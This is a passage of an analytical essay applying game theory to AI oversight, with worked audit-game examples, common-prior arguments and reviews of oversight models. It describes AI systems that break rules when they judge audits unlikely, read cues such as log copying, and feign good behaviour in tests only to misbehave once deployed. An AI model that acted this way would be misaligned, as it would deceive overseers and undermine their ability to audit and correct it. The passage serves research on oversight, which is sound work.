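Only the suspicious overseer audits, so p is 0.05 for the bold system and 0.9 for the wary one. The bold system expects 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 from violating and 0 from complying, so it violates. The wary system expects 1 − 5 × 0.9 = −3.5 from violating, so it complies. The suspicious overseer is sure of a violation, so it audits and loses 1 rather than 10. The trusting overseer is sure of compliance, so it doesn't audit, expecting to lose nothing rather than 1.

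All four types are rational, and none of them gives any probability to a type outside the table. Each is therefore certain that the other side is rational, certain that the other side is certain of this, and so on. So everyone's rationality is common knowledge for every pairing of system and overseer. (In this literature, "knowing" something usually means giving it probability 1.)

The bold system could have any p below 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the wary one any p above 0.2 instead of 0.9. At exactly 0.2, either action is rational. The assumption is therefore consistent with every p from 0 to 1. If we see the system comply, we can still infer only that p is at least 0.2.

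Common knowledge of rationality does not rule out an overseer who is certain of something false, which happens in two of the four possible meetings. When a bold system meets a trusting overseer, the overseer is certain that the system will comply, and misses the violation. When a wary system meets a suspicious overseer, the overseer is certain that the system has broken the rule, audits it, and finds nothing.

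### Why these types have no common prior

The four types disagree in a way that differences in information cannot explain. *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty* (Guarino and Tsakas, 2021) defines a common prior for a model like this one as a single probability distribution over all possible situations. The distribution must give every type a positive probability, and conditioning it on a type must yield that type's beliefs.

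If such a distribution existed, the probability that a wary system meets a suspicious overseer would have to be 0, because the suspicious overseer is sure that the system is bold. But the wary system thinks the overseer is suspicious with probability 0.9, so the same probability would also have to be 0.9 times the probability of a wary system, which is positive. This is a contradiction. Allowing the prior to give some types probability 0 doesn't help. The wary system would then need probability 0, and by the same argument about a bold system meeting a trusting overseer, so would the bold one, but the probabilities of the two must add up to 1.

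The conflict remains even if the overseers are not completely certain. The wary system thinks a suspicious overseer much more likely than the bold system does. Under a common prior, a suspicious overseer would therefore be more likely than a trusting one to face a wary system, so it would have to think a violation less likely. But the suspicious overseer audits and the trusting one does not, which is rational only if the suspicious overseer thinks a violation at least as likely as the trusting one does.

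Brandenburger and Dekel show that common knowledge of rationality permits exactly this sort of difference. They imagine a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. The players may disagree about how the mediator chooses, but each finds it best to follow its own recommendation, whatever it is. The rationalizable actions are those that players can take under some such arrangement. In the audit game, a system advised to comply might think it 90 per cent likely that the mediator advised an audit, while an overseer advised to audit is certain that the mediator advised a violation. Most applications in economics also assume that everyone has the same prior about the mediator, which gives a correlated equilibrium.

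Experience need not remove such disagreements. Bernheim proves that in finite games, players who always expect the other to repeat its last action eventually play only rationalizable actions. In the audit game, this rules out no actions. After a round of compliance and an audit, the overseer stops auditing. The system then starts violating, the overseer resumes auditing, and the system returns to complying, which restarts the cycle. Bernheim points out that players who realise the game is repeating are playing a different, larger game, and they need not settle on an equilibrium of the small one.

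### When auditing always pays

Elimination gives a definite answer if the overseer has a reason to audit that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour. Suppose a regulator pays the overseer 2 for every audit. The overseer then gets 1 from auditing, whether the system complies or violates. Without an audit, it gets 0 if the system complies and −10 if the system violates. Auditing is better in both cases, so the first round eliminates not auditing. The system knows this, so p must be 1. The second round eliminates violating, because the system would be sure to lose 4.

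This requires only the first few steps of the infinite chain of knowledge. For p to be 1, the system must know the overseer's payoffs and that the overseer is rational. To be sure that the system complies, the overseer must know that the system is rational and knows both of these facts. Even then the overseer will keep auditing, because auditing gives it a higher payoff than not auditing.

The same reasoning can also produce a bad outcome. If the overseer loses 11 by auditing and there is no payment, it loses less by missing a violation than by looking for one. The overseer therefore never audits, p must be 0, and the system violates.

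Making audits free would not determine p. An overseer who thinks there is any chance of a violation would then prefer to audit, but one who is certain of compliance would be indifferent. A system could therefore expect no audit because it thinks the overseer is certain that it will comply. All four actions survive, and p can again take any value. Bernheim sees nothing strictly irrational in this, but he finds such certainty implausible. He suggests a refinement in which players have a small chance of taking any action by mistake, which would rule out not auditing in this version of the game. Dekel and Gul point out that this kind of caution conflicts with common certainty of rationality, because a player who thinks the other might do anything cannot be certain that the other will act rationally.

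Elimination can also rule out one action while leaving beliefs about the others open. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, but the overseer can choose its own audit, which costs 1, an outside firm's audit, which finds the same violations but costs 12, or no audit. Its own audit is always cheaper than the outside one, so the system must give the outside audit a probability of 0. It can still divide the remaining probability in any way between an internal audit and no audit. In general, any division of probability among the surviving actions is consistent with common knowledge of rationality, so elimination fixes a player's belief about the other's action only when a single action survives.

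Common knowledge of rationality never fixes beliefs about facts that nobody in the game chooses. Suppose the regulator's payment makes p equal to 1, but the audit tool finds a violation only with probability d. By the earlier formula for imperfect audits, violating is then worth 1 − 5d to the system. A system that thinks d is 0.1 violates, even though it is certain of an audit, while one that thinks d is 0.5 complies. Elimination removes choices that are never a best reply given a player's payoffs, and d is not a player's choice, so no round can rule out a value of d. Elimination also can't settle what the system believes about its log files. The system that saw a process copying them took this as a sign of an audit, but it could have held the opposite view and been just as rational.

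### What Nash equilibrium needs

Many applications of game theory assume more than rationalizability. They assume a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The audit game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which the overseer audits with probability 0.2 and the system violates with probability 0.1. At these probabilities both players are indifferent between their actions, so neither can gain by changing. An overseer who could assume that beliefs are in equilibrium would know that p is 0.2.

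Aumann and Brandenburger interpret the probabilities as beliefs, so neither player has to randomize. The system and the overseer each choose one action. The system's probability of an audit, p, is 0.2, and the overseer's probability of a violation, q, is 0.1. They prove that in a two-player game, p and q form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know p and q, even if none of this is common knowledge.

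The proof is short in the audit game:

- If p were above 0.2, the overseer would know this and be certain that the system complies, so q would be 0. The system would know that q is 0 and be certain that the overseer doesn't audit, so p would be 0. This is a contradiction.
- If p were below 0.2, the overseer would be certain of a violation, so q would be 1. The system would know this and be certain of an audit, so p would be 1, which is also a contradiction.
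- So p is 0.2. If q were above 0.1, the system would be certain of an audit, and if q were below 0.1, it would be certain that there is none. Since p is neither 1 nor 0, q must be 0.1.

The theorem can't help an overseer learn p, because it applies only if the overseer already knows p. It could help an outsider, such as a regulator, who has good grounds for thinking that the system and the overseer know each other's beliefs. But it is hard to see where those grounds would come from if neither the system's choices nor its rationality determines p.

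The condition is also stronger than it may look. Dekel and Gul stress that it makes the players' beliefs about each other's probabilities correct, whereas players can in general be certain of something and wrong. The four types show that a pair can be far from equilibrium when only one side meets the condition. When a bold system meets a suspicious overseer, the overseer is certain, correctly, that p is 0.05. But the system thinks it 95 per cent likely that it faces a trusting overseer, for whom q is 0, when in fact q is 1.

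Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that if both players are rational and each knows what the other will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. In the audit game, no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, because one side would always do better by switching. So if the system and the overseer are both rational, the system can't always foresee audits while the overseer always foresees violations.

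Bernheim regards the expectation that people will play a Nash equilibrium as a matter of psychology. He compares it with two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Natives tend to choose Grand Central Station and tourists the Empire State Building, so pairs from the same background often succeed. If a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, there is no obvious choice. An AI system and its overseer may be more like the mixed pair. A system that has learned a lot of game theory from its training data might expect the textbook equilibrium, but that expectation would come from its training, and an overseer would need separate evidence for it.

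With more than two players, Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem also assumes a common prior and common knowledge of everyone's beliefs about the others' actions. Tan and Werlang give an example of three players who know each other's beliefs completely and whose rationality is common knowledge, but who are not in equilibrium because any two of them disagree about the third. An AI system and two teams watching it could be in the same position even if nobody had any secrets.

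### When the payoffs are uncertain

So far we have assumed that the system knows exactly what the overseer wants. In practice it may not know how much an audit costs or whether a regulator pays for it. Dekel and Gul explain that elimination still works, but we must apply it separately to each type of player, given what that type knows about the payoffs. The results can be more informative than in the original game.

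Suppose the system thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the regulator pays the overseer 2 per audit, and this is common knowledge. The overseer knows whether it gets the payment. An overseer who gets it always audits, so p is at least 0.3. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the system complies. An overseer who doesn't get the payment can work this out, and has no reason to audit a system that is certain to comply. The system can work that out too, so p is exactly 0.3.

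If the chance of a payment is only 10 per cent, the reasoning stops after the first step. We learn that p is at least 0.1, but the system might still comply or violate, and an unpaid overseer might or might not audit, so p could be anything from 0.1 to 1.

In the version with a definite answer, the 0.3 came from the system's belief about how the overseer is paid. Elimination turned this into a belief about what the overseer will do, but it couldn't have supplied the number. To use this argument, overseers would first have to find out what the system believes about their incentives. That may be easier than finding out p directly, since overseers can publish their contracts and budgets, though the system would have to believe what it reads.

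Much more remote doubts about payoffs can also determine p. Imagine a chain of types in which only overseer 0 gets the payment and each later type is certain that it faces the type before it:

| Type | Certain that it faces | Action |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer 0 (paid)** | anyone | audits |
| **AI 1** | overseer 0 | complies |
| **Overseer 2** | AI 1 | does not audit |
| **AI 3** | overseer 2 | violates |
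| **Overseer 4** | AI 3 | audits |
| **AI 5** | overseer 4 | complies |

Elimination leaves every type in this chain with a single action, so p is 1 for AI 1, 0 for AI 3 and 1 for AI 5. The pattern continues indefinitely, so AI 101 is certain of an audit and AI 103 is certain that there won't be one. Both are sure that the overseer has the ordinary payoffs, sure that the overseer is sure that they do, and so on for a hundred levels. The paid overseer appears only at level 101 of AI 101's beliefs and level 103 of AI 103's.

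Values in between are also possible. Overseer 100 audits and overseer 102 doesn't, so a system that assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 must have a p of exactly 0.3. A doubt a hundred levels up can therefore fix p at any value, even though exact common knowledge of the ordinary payoffs does not restrict p. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz analysed this sensitivity to remote beliefs for games in general in 2007. To exploit it, an overseer would have to know what the system believes at the 101st level, and it is doubtful that a real system has any beliefs at that level.

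## What a common prior would let overseers infer

Even when rationality is common knowledge, an AI system and its overseer can be suspicious of each other in ways that no difference in information could explain. Most economic models rule out such disagreements by assuming a common prior. That assumption would also let overseers use their own probabilities to infer an AI system's.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) states the common prior assumption formally. Each state in a finite set Ω specifies everything that anyone is uncertain about, including what every player does. Player i has a prior pⁱ over Ω and a partition of Ω, which divides the states into cells that don't overlap. The player learns only which cell contains the true state. The assumption is that all players have the same prior, so p¹ = p² = … = pⁿ. Economists also call it the Harsanyi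 doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who pioneered the study of games in which players have private information.

Aumann argues that including the players' own actions in the states doesn't deny them a choice, because the states describe the view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose.

An overseer and a system that share a prior can still disagree if they have different information. Suppose a fixed schedule determines which tasks are audited, and both start with the numbers from the log file example. An audit has a probability of 0.1, and a process copies the system's logs in 90 per cent of audited tasks and 30 per cent of the others. An overseer who has read the schedule assigns an audit a probability of 1 or 0. The system's probability is 0.25 if it sees the copying and 0.01/0.64, or about 0.016, if it doesn't.

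An overseer who knows what the system saw can therefore calculate p exactly, and one who doesn't can narrow it to two values. The system sees the copying in 36 per cent of tasks, so its average probability is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.016, which is 0.1 again. Under any common prior, the system may overestimate the chance of an audit on one occasion and underestimate it on another, but the overseers can't predict that it will err in one direction on average.

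### When beliefs are out in the open

The best-known consequence of a common prior is the agreement theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

The proof is short. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* starts from the smallest set of states M that contains the true state and consists of whole cells of both partitions. It is common knowledge that the true state lies in M, and common knowledge can't narrow the possibilities further. Suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior for event E is q₁. Then this person must have the posterior q₁ in every one of their cells in M. For each such cell H,

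P(E and H) = q₁ · P(H).

Adding these equations over all cells in M gives P(E and M) = q₁ · P(M), so q₁ is the prior probability of E given M. By the same argument, the second person's posterior is also the prior probability of E given M. Since they have the same prior, the two posteriors are equal.

Two parties with a common prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Suppose there are four equally likely tasks, and audits happen on tasks 1 and 4. The AI system learns only whether its task is one of the first two or one of the last two. A regulator, who has no say in the audits, learns only whether it is task 4. On task 1, the system thinks an audit has a probability of 1/2, the regulator thinks 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But the regulator can't rule out task 3. On task 3, the system couldn't rule out task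 4, where the regulator would be certain of an audit. So the regulator's probability is not common knowledge.

The probabilities would become common knowledge if the system and the regulator kept announcing them. The regulator learns nothing from the system's first announcement of 1/2. The regulator then announces 1/3, which publicly rules out task 4. If the task were 3, the system would now know it and announce 0. Instead it announces 1/2 again, so the regulator rules out task 3 and also moves to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges end in agreement whenever the number of states is finite.

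Overseers can't use the theorem to find out what p is, because it applies only when p is already common knowledge. It is more useful for testing the common-prior assumption. If overseers and a system exchange honest probabilities, update on them correctly and still disagree, they did not start from a common prior. But a system with a stake in the answer may not be honest, and then neither agreement nor disagreement shows much.

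### Rational players with a common prior

Aumann's later theorem can yield a value for p without anyone announcing it. It shows that if players share a prior and every player is rational in every state of the model, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Rationality in every state amounts to common knowledge of rationality.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator gives each player a private recommendation drawn from a distribution both players know, and neither player gains by disobeying. Aumann's example is the game of chicken. Two cautious players get 6 each, two bold ones get 0, and a bold player who meets a cautious one gets 7 while the other gets 2. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three pairs with at least one cautious player, each with probability 1/3. A player told to be cautious thinks the other is equally likely to be cautious or bold, so the expected payoff is 4 from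 obeying and 3.5 from being bold. A player told to be bold knows the other is cautious, so obeying gives 7 and being cautious gives 6. Each player gets 5 on average, more than the 4⅔ they would get in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't need a real mediator, because whatever the players have learned can serve the same purpose. A rational player's action in each of its cells is at least as good as any other. That action is therefore also at least as good on average across all the cells where the player takes it, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

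Without a common prior, the players may disagree about the distribution, as Brandenburger and Dekel allow. Aumann calls the result a subjective correlated equilibrium and says it restricts behaviour very little. In one of his examples, two players in a zero-sum game each expect to win 3.

### The audit game with a common prior

Let x(V, A) be the common prior's probability that the system violates and the overseer audits, and similarly for C (comply) and N (no audit). The payoffs in the audit game give four conditions:

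- For the system to be willing to comply, 4x(C, A) ≥ x(C, N).
- For the system to be willing to violate, x(V, N) ≥ 4x(V, A).
- For the overseer to be willing to audit, 9x(V, A) ≥ x(C, A).
- For the overseer to be willing not to audit, x(C, N) ≥ 9x(V, N).

For instance, an audit saves the overseer 9 if the system violates and costs it 1 if the system complies, which gives the third condition. Together they form a chain:

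x(C, N) ≥ 9x(V, N) ≥ 36x(V, A) ≥ 4x(C, A) ≥ x(C, N).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so every inequality in it must be an equality. Since the four probabilities also add up to 1, they are as follows.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI complies** | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| **AI violates** | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The system violates with probability 0.1. The probability of an audit is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2 when the system complies and 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 when it violates.

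This holds no matter what else the system has learned. A rational system complies only if p is at least 0.2. Since p averages 0.2 over the occasions when it complies, p must be 0.2 on every one of them. The system violates only if p is at most 0.2, so by the same reasoning p is 0.2 whenever it violates. The numbers are the same as in the Nash equilibrium, but Aumann and Brandenburger's argument for that equilibrium required the overseer to know p in advance, whereas here the overseer can work p out from the payoffs.

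This result also implies that the system can't learn anything about audits from the log files if the overseer chooses rationally whether to audit. Suppose it could, with the same numbers as before. The system would comply when it saw the copying and violate when it didn't. An overseer who wasn't auditing would expect the system to see no copying, and therefore to violate, 70 per cent of the time, so not auditing would be irrational. If log files do raise a rational system's p from 0.1 to 0.25, then either audits depend on a schedule or something else outside these payoffs, or the common prior assumption is false.

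### What the overseer must already know

The 0.2 is the system's threshold for violating, g/(g + l), where g is what the system gains from an unaudited violation and l is what it loses from an audited one. The overseer must therefore already know g and l to calculate p. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a similar game in which a violator gains 2 if not inspected and loses 1 if inspected, so the probability of an inspection has to be 2/3 to make the violator indifferent.

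The overseer's payoffs don't affect p. If the overseer loses 100 instead of 10 when it misses a violation, the probability of a violation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but p stays at 0.2. A common prior therefore lets overseers infer the system's beliefs from its preferences, but they have to learn those preferences some other way.

An overseer who is unsure about the system's preferences can include them in the states. Suppose the common prior gives a 5 per cent chance that the system has the payoffs above and a 95 per cent chance that it gains nothing from violations and always complies. Without evidence about which kind it faces, the overseer thinks the chance of a violation is at most 5 per cent. This is below its 10 per cent threshold, so it never audits. Both kinds of system can work this out, so p is 0, and the kind that gains from violations always violates.

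This answer is exact too, but it requires everyone to agree on the 5 per cent. A system that thought its overseers were more suspicious could have a much higher p.

The audit game has only one correlated equilibrium because the players' preferences form a cycle. Games in which both sides want to coordinate usually have many. Suppose the system decides whether to ask for a review while the overseer decides whether to keep a reviewer on duty. If the system asks and a reviewer is there, each side gains 2. If the system asks and no reviewer is there, the system loses 1. If a reviewer is there and the system doesn't ask, the overseer loses 1. All other payoffs are 0. The system asks if it thinks the chance of finding a reviewer is at least 1/3, and the overseer provides one if it thinks the chance of a request is at least 1/3.

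In one equilibrium the system always asks and there is always a reviewer, so the system is certain of finding one. In another the system never asks and there is never a reviewer, so it is certain that it wouldn't find one. A mediator can also produce a request with a reviewer and a request without one, each with probability 1/4, and neither a request nor a reviewer with probability 1/2. A system that asks then thinks its chance of finding a reviewer is 1/2. Other equilibria give every other value between 0 and 1. Overseers who know the payoffs, and know that there is *some* common prior, therefore still can't tell how likely the system thinks it is to find a reviewer.

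### Models of AI oversight

Researchers who model AI oversight mathematically often stipulate what the AI system knows about its overseer. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, come closest to avoiding this. At each step, an AI system either acts on its own or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees. The human can correct the system only if it asks. Their model has no prior over hidden preferences or abilities, because neither side has any. Instead, both sides learn from experience.

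The paper's main theorem is that if the system does better by acting alone than by asking, acting alone can't be worse for the human. This requires the system's and the human's incentives to have a shared component that changes in step with each side's payoff when that side changes its behaviour. It also requires that the human doesn't otherwise benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the system and the human identical rewards, so that both lose from unsafe actions, questions and oversight. The theorem therefore depends on the system's preferences, not on a prior about the human.

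In a simulated grid with lava in the way, the share of runs with a violation fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. In another experiment, language models played both roles, including the human's. After successful training, each side responds well to what the other does, so on the as-if view the system has roughly correct beliefs about its overseer. But because the two learned together, a system that later worked with a different overseer might still expect the first overseer's habits.

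The guarantee also weakens if the system has private goals. Overman and Bayati show that if each side's reward includes a private part of at most κ per step, a change that benefits the system can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for a single step into lava.

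In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) restores the assumption of a common prior. The human privately knows what she values and the AI system privately knows whether its proposed action is safe, but both start from the same joint prior over these facts. After each round, the belief that follows from all public information is common knowledge.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot has discovered that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks the chance of a hazard is 0.3, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot proceed. She would therefore trust it even if it asked, unless she treated the question as evidence of danger. She would oversee it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/1270, or about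 0.34. The robot knows her prior, so it predicts that she won't step in. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

The prediction depends on the robot knowing the operator's prior. If she thought the chance of a hazard was 0.4, she would expect −78 from the action and stop it if asked. A robot that wrongly thought she believed 0.3 would stay silent to avoid losing 100 by asking, and would cause a loss of 840. If she believed 0.3 and the robot thought she believed 0.4, it would ask, she would ignore it, and the total loss would be 940. Neither mistake can happen in the model because the prior is common knowledge.

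Tong also describes a way to avoid the problem. If everyone understands that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, the operator stops the action whenever it asks, whatever her prior was. The robot still needs a belief about what she values, since some operators would want to proceed anyway. It should ask if it thinks the chance that she would want to stop is more than 100/840, or about 12 per cent. I find this more promising than trying to ensure that the robot knows her prior, although it requires both to understand the question in the same way.

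### Whether this is a test

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a system that may feign good behaviour in tests. The overseer has a prior probability that the system is misaligned, runs N tests that look exactly like the real task, and erases the system's memory between them. The system knows the structure of the game but can't tell whether its current task is a test. A misaligned system gets a payoff of R if it misbehaves in the real task, −1 if it behaves well there, and 0 if the overseer never deploys it.

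Suppose the overseer commits to deploying only a system that behaves well in every test. The misaligned system can't treat tests differently from the real task, so it behaves well with the same probability γ each time. Its expected payoff is

γᴺ · ((1 − γ)R − γ),

which is highest when γ = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1). If R = 1 and there is one test, γ is 0.25, and the system passes a quarter of the time. With nine tests, γ rises to 0.45, but the system passes all nine less than once in a thousand attempts.

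The prior probability that the system is misaligned doesn't appear in this formula. When the overseer can commit, the system needs to know only the number of tests and the rule for deployment. If it is wrong about these, the overseer's forecast will be wrong too. With R = 1, a system that expects 99 tests behaves well with probability 0.495. If there is only one test, it passes almost half the time, instead of the quarter of the time the overseer would forecast.

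Without commitment, the system has to work out what the overseer will find worthwhile, which can depend on the overseer's prior. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests can still screen out misaligned systems if their memory is erased. If a system remembers earlier tasks, tests are useless because it can recognise the last possible task as the real one and misbehave then.

The model also assumes that no clue reveals deployment with certainty. Chen and colleagues allow the system to see clues, even quite accurate ones, provided that each clue has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. A clue that appeared only in deployment would let the system behave well in all the tests and misbehave afterwards.

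Even with a common prior and a known game, it can be unclear how likely the system should think it is that its current task is a test, because philosophers disagree about how to form beliefs when memory is erased. With one test and γ = 0.25, every run of the game includes a test and a quarter of runs also include a real task. The self-indication assumption counts tasks, so the chance that the current one is real is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The self-sampling assumption divides each run's probability equally among its tasks, which gives 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that each method, combined with a suitable decision rule, is compatible with the plan that was best in advance. Two rational systems could therefore share a prior with the overseer and behave identically, yet one would put the chance of a test at 80 per cent and the other at 87.5 per cent.

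### The cost of assuming the wrong prior

Overseers can try to establish a shared belief by committing to an audit rate. In the repeated inspection game that von Stengel analyses, if the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain. But the inspectee has to know about the commitment and believe it.

Suppose overseers audit 25 per cent of tasks and assume that the AI system knows this. Since 0.25 is above the threshold of 0.2, they expect the system to comply and their own loss to be 0.25 per task. If the system actually believes that p = 0.05, it expects to gain 0.75 from each violation, so it violates every time. The overseers then lose 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75 per task, 31 times what they expected. The system also loses, averaging 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 per task instead of the 0 it would have got by complying.

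The first audit would show the overseers that something was wrong, but not the cause. The system might think audits are rarer than they are, or it might know the true rate but lose only 2 when caught, which makes its threshold 1/3 and violating the right choice. Overseers who are sure of the common prior would conclude that the system's preferences were wrong. If the system had actually misjudged the audit rate, they might raise the penalty when they should have made their audits more visible.

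*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) describes a similar problem between AI systems deployed by different developers. Models of such encounters usually assume a common prior over each side's private information. But many priors may be reasonable, particularly for a system whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Clifton calls choosing among them the prior selection problem.

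In the example, one system, Threatener, makes a threat to demand resources from another, Target, which doesn't know whether Threatener is committed to carrying it out. Suppose Target would lose 1 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. Target then gives in if it thinks the chance that Threatener is committed is above 0.1. A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects Target to give in, which it predicts using its own prior. If Threatener's prior for commitment is 0.25 and Target's is 0.05, Threatener makes the threat, Target refuses, and Threatener carries it out, which is the worst outcome for both. This can't happen with a common prior. Either both think the chance is above 0.1 and Target gives in, or neither does and a committed Threatener doesn't make the threat.

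Like the overseers with the 25 per cent audit rate, Threatener mistakenly uses its own probability to predict what someone with a different probability will do.

Clifton suggests that developers could coordinate in advance on how their systems form such beliefs. Developers could agree on a measure of how well a probability fits the data that both sides have observed, and have both systems use the probability that fits best. Averaging the probabilities the systems report wouldn't work well, because Target would have an incentive to understate its belief that the threat is real.

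One commenter on the post replied that this is just part of the broader problem that agents don't know enough about their partners, and that developers who could coordinate so closely might as well deploy a single system. The commenter also doubted that both sides could have well-specified beliefs about each other, since each would then have a belief about a belief about itself. Another commenter, Michael Dennis, answered that game theorists normally avoid this regress by giving everyone beliefs over one set of possible worlds, which include what each agent remembers. The agents don't need the same prior over these worlds for their beliefs about each other to make sense. But if they do share one, much of the hierarchy of beliefs collapses, leaving far less to keep track of. Clifton agreed and added that someone still has to choose the prior.

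A developer overseeing its own system has an advantage over two rival developers, because it trains one of the parties. It could publish its audit records and train the system to predict audits from them. With thousands of recorded tasks, most reasonable measures of fit would give almost the same audit rate. The records would help much less with predicting events they don't cover, such as what the overseers would do if they caught the system sabotaging their work. The probability of each response would depend mostly on the prior the developer had chosen, and the developer would still have to check that the system had adopted it.

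## Whether rational agents must share a prior

A developer would not need to choose a prior for its AI system if rationality allowed only one. John Harsanyi believed something close to this. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) describes his view that perfectly rational people with the same information would not disagree. If he was right, an overseer who knew everything a rational AI system had learned could work out p, the probability the system assigns to an audit, by asking what probability they would assign on the same evidence.

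### The case for a common prior

Aumann defends the common prior assumption by arguing that differences in probability should reflect only differences in information. Suppose the system puts the chance of an audit at 0.1 and a regulator puts it at 0.3. If they have exactly the same information, it is natural to suspect that at least one of them has made a mistake.

Some philosophers defend a similar view, the Uniqueness Thesis. According to Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the thesis holds that for any body of evidence and any claim, only one attitude to the claim is fully rational. Harsanyi proposed ways of finding the right probabilities, such as preferring simple hypotheses and treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them.

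How useful the assumption of a shared prior is depends on what counts as information. Aumann was willing to include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. For an AI system, this would presumably cover its training data and perhaps its architecture. The assumption then becomes very hard to refute, because any two agents who disagree will differ in some of this information. But it also becomes nearly useless to overseers. To calculate p, they would have to know what probability the shared prior gives to an audit, conditional on the system having been trained on a particular collection of text, and nobody knows how to work that out.

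Economists also have a practical reason for the assumption. Hellman describes a common worry that without it "anything is possible", since a theorist could explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable priors. Hédoin replies that economists already let preferences differ from person to person, which gives them just as much freedom. The audit game supports his point, because a theorist can explain any violation either by a low p or by a large gain from getting away with it.

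Robin Hanson argued in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that rational agents must have the same prior if they agree closely enough about how they both got their priors. His argument supposes that the overseer and the system each have probabilities, called pre-priors, before either knows which prior it will get. He requires each agent's actual prior to be what its pre-prior would become on learning which priors everyone received. An agent that meets this condition must think that it would have received a different prior only if the facts had been likely to be different too. It must also think that, given its own prior, the other agent's prior carries no further information about the facts.

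This argument is more convincing for two people with similar upbringings than for a person and a language model. An overseer's expectations about audits come from working in the organisation that carries them out, while a model's come from training on text, most of which has nothing to do with that organisation. The overseer could reasonably think that its own prior is more accurate about audits. To keep a different prior, the model would have to believe that its own is more accurate, which seems hard to defend for audits but easier for subjects on which the model has seen far more evidence than any person.

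### Personal probabilities

Savage's theorem gives no support to a common prior. His postulates apply to each agent's ranking of acts separately, so two systems can satisfy all of them even if one thinks an audit has a 2 per cent chance and the other thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. The theorem also derives each agent's utilities and probabilities from the same ranking. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists then accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are.

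One possible answer is that probabilities have facts to match. This works fairly well for a lottery and for natural events that recur often enough to have a stable frequency. Hédoin argues that it fails for most social events because how likely they are depends on what people believe about them.

Harsanyi's criteria can go wrong in the audit game, because they can give each side a probability that it would have to abandon if it knew the other side was using them too. Suppose the system has no evidence about audits and treats an audit and no audit as equally likely. Its p is 0.5, so it complies. The overseer reasons the same way about violations, arrives at 0.5, and audits. But if the system knew the overseer reasoned this way, it would be certain of an audit, and if the overseer knew the same about the system, it would be certain of compliance and wouldn't audit.

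Hédoin also discusses the suggestion that common priors come from a common culture. People who know that they belong to the same community may share expectations about how its members behave. A language model trained on human writing has absorbed much of that culture, and may well expect people to queue or to stop at red lights. It is less clear what human culture implies about how often a company inspects its AI systems, because the practice is recent and shared expectations have had little time to form.

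The most familiar evidence against a common prior is that reasonable people disagree openly, which the agreement theorem rules out if they share a prior. Scientists argue for decades, and jurors stay divided after long deliberation, without seeming irrational. It also appears common for investors to trade shares merely because they disagree about what the shares are worth. Similar theorems imply that investors with a common prior wouldn't do this, since each would take the other's willingness to trade as a warning.

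Lederman argues that such disagreements don't settle whether the parties share a prior. Besides a common prior, Aumann's proof requires, among other things, common knowledge that this *is* their prior and that everyone updates on it correctly. Lederman constructs cases in which two agents share a prior, update correctly on true evidence and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but still disagree because they lack common knowledge of one of these facts. This could easily happen between an overseer and an AI system. If the overseer reports a lower probability than the system expected, the system may attribute this to a peculiar prior rather than to evidence the overseer has seen. Persistent disagreement therefore shows that the two don't have a *commonly known* common prior, but they might still have the same one.

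### A prior that nobody held

Another objection is that the meaning of the common prior assumption may be unclear. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguishes two ways of reading a model like Aumann's. On the first, the players actually held their priors at some earlier time and have learned things since. The assumption is then a factual claim about that time, but nothing in Savage's theory supports it. The players must also have had probabilities for their own future actions, which Gul considers problematic.

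On the second reading, there was no earlier time. The model describes what each player believes now, what each believes about the others' beliefs, and so on. Only one of the model's states is real, and the theorist adds the others to represent the players' uncertainty. The priors are then what Gul, quoted by Hédoin, calls "artifacts of a notational device". According to *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, this makes both the common prior assumption and Aumann's conclusion about equilibrium impossible to interpret.

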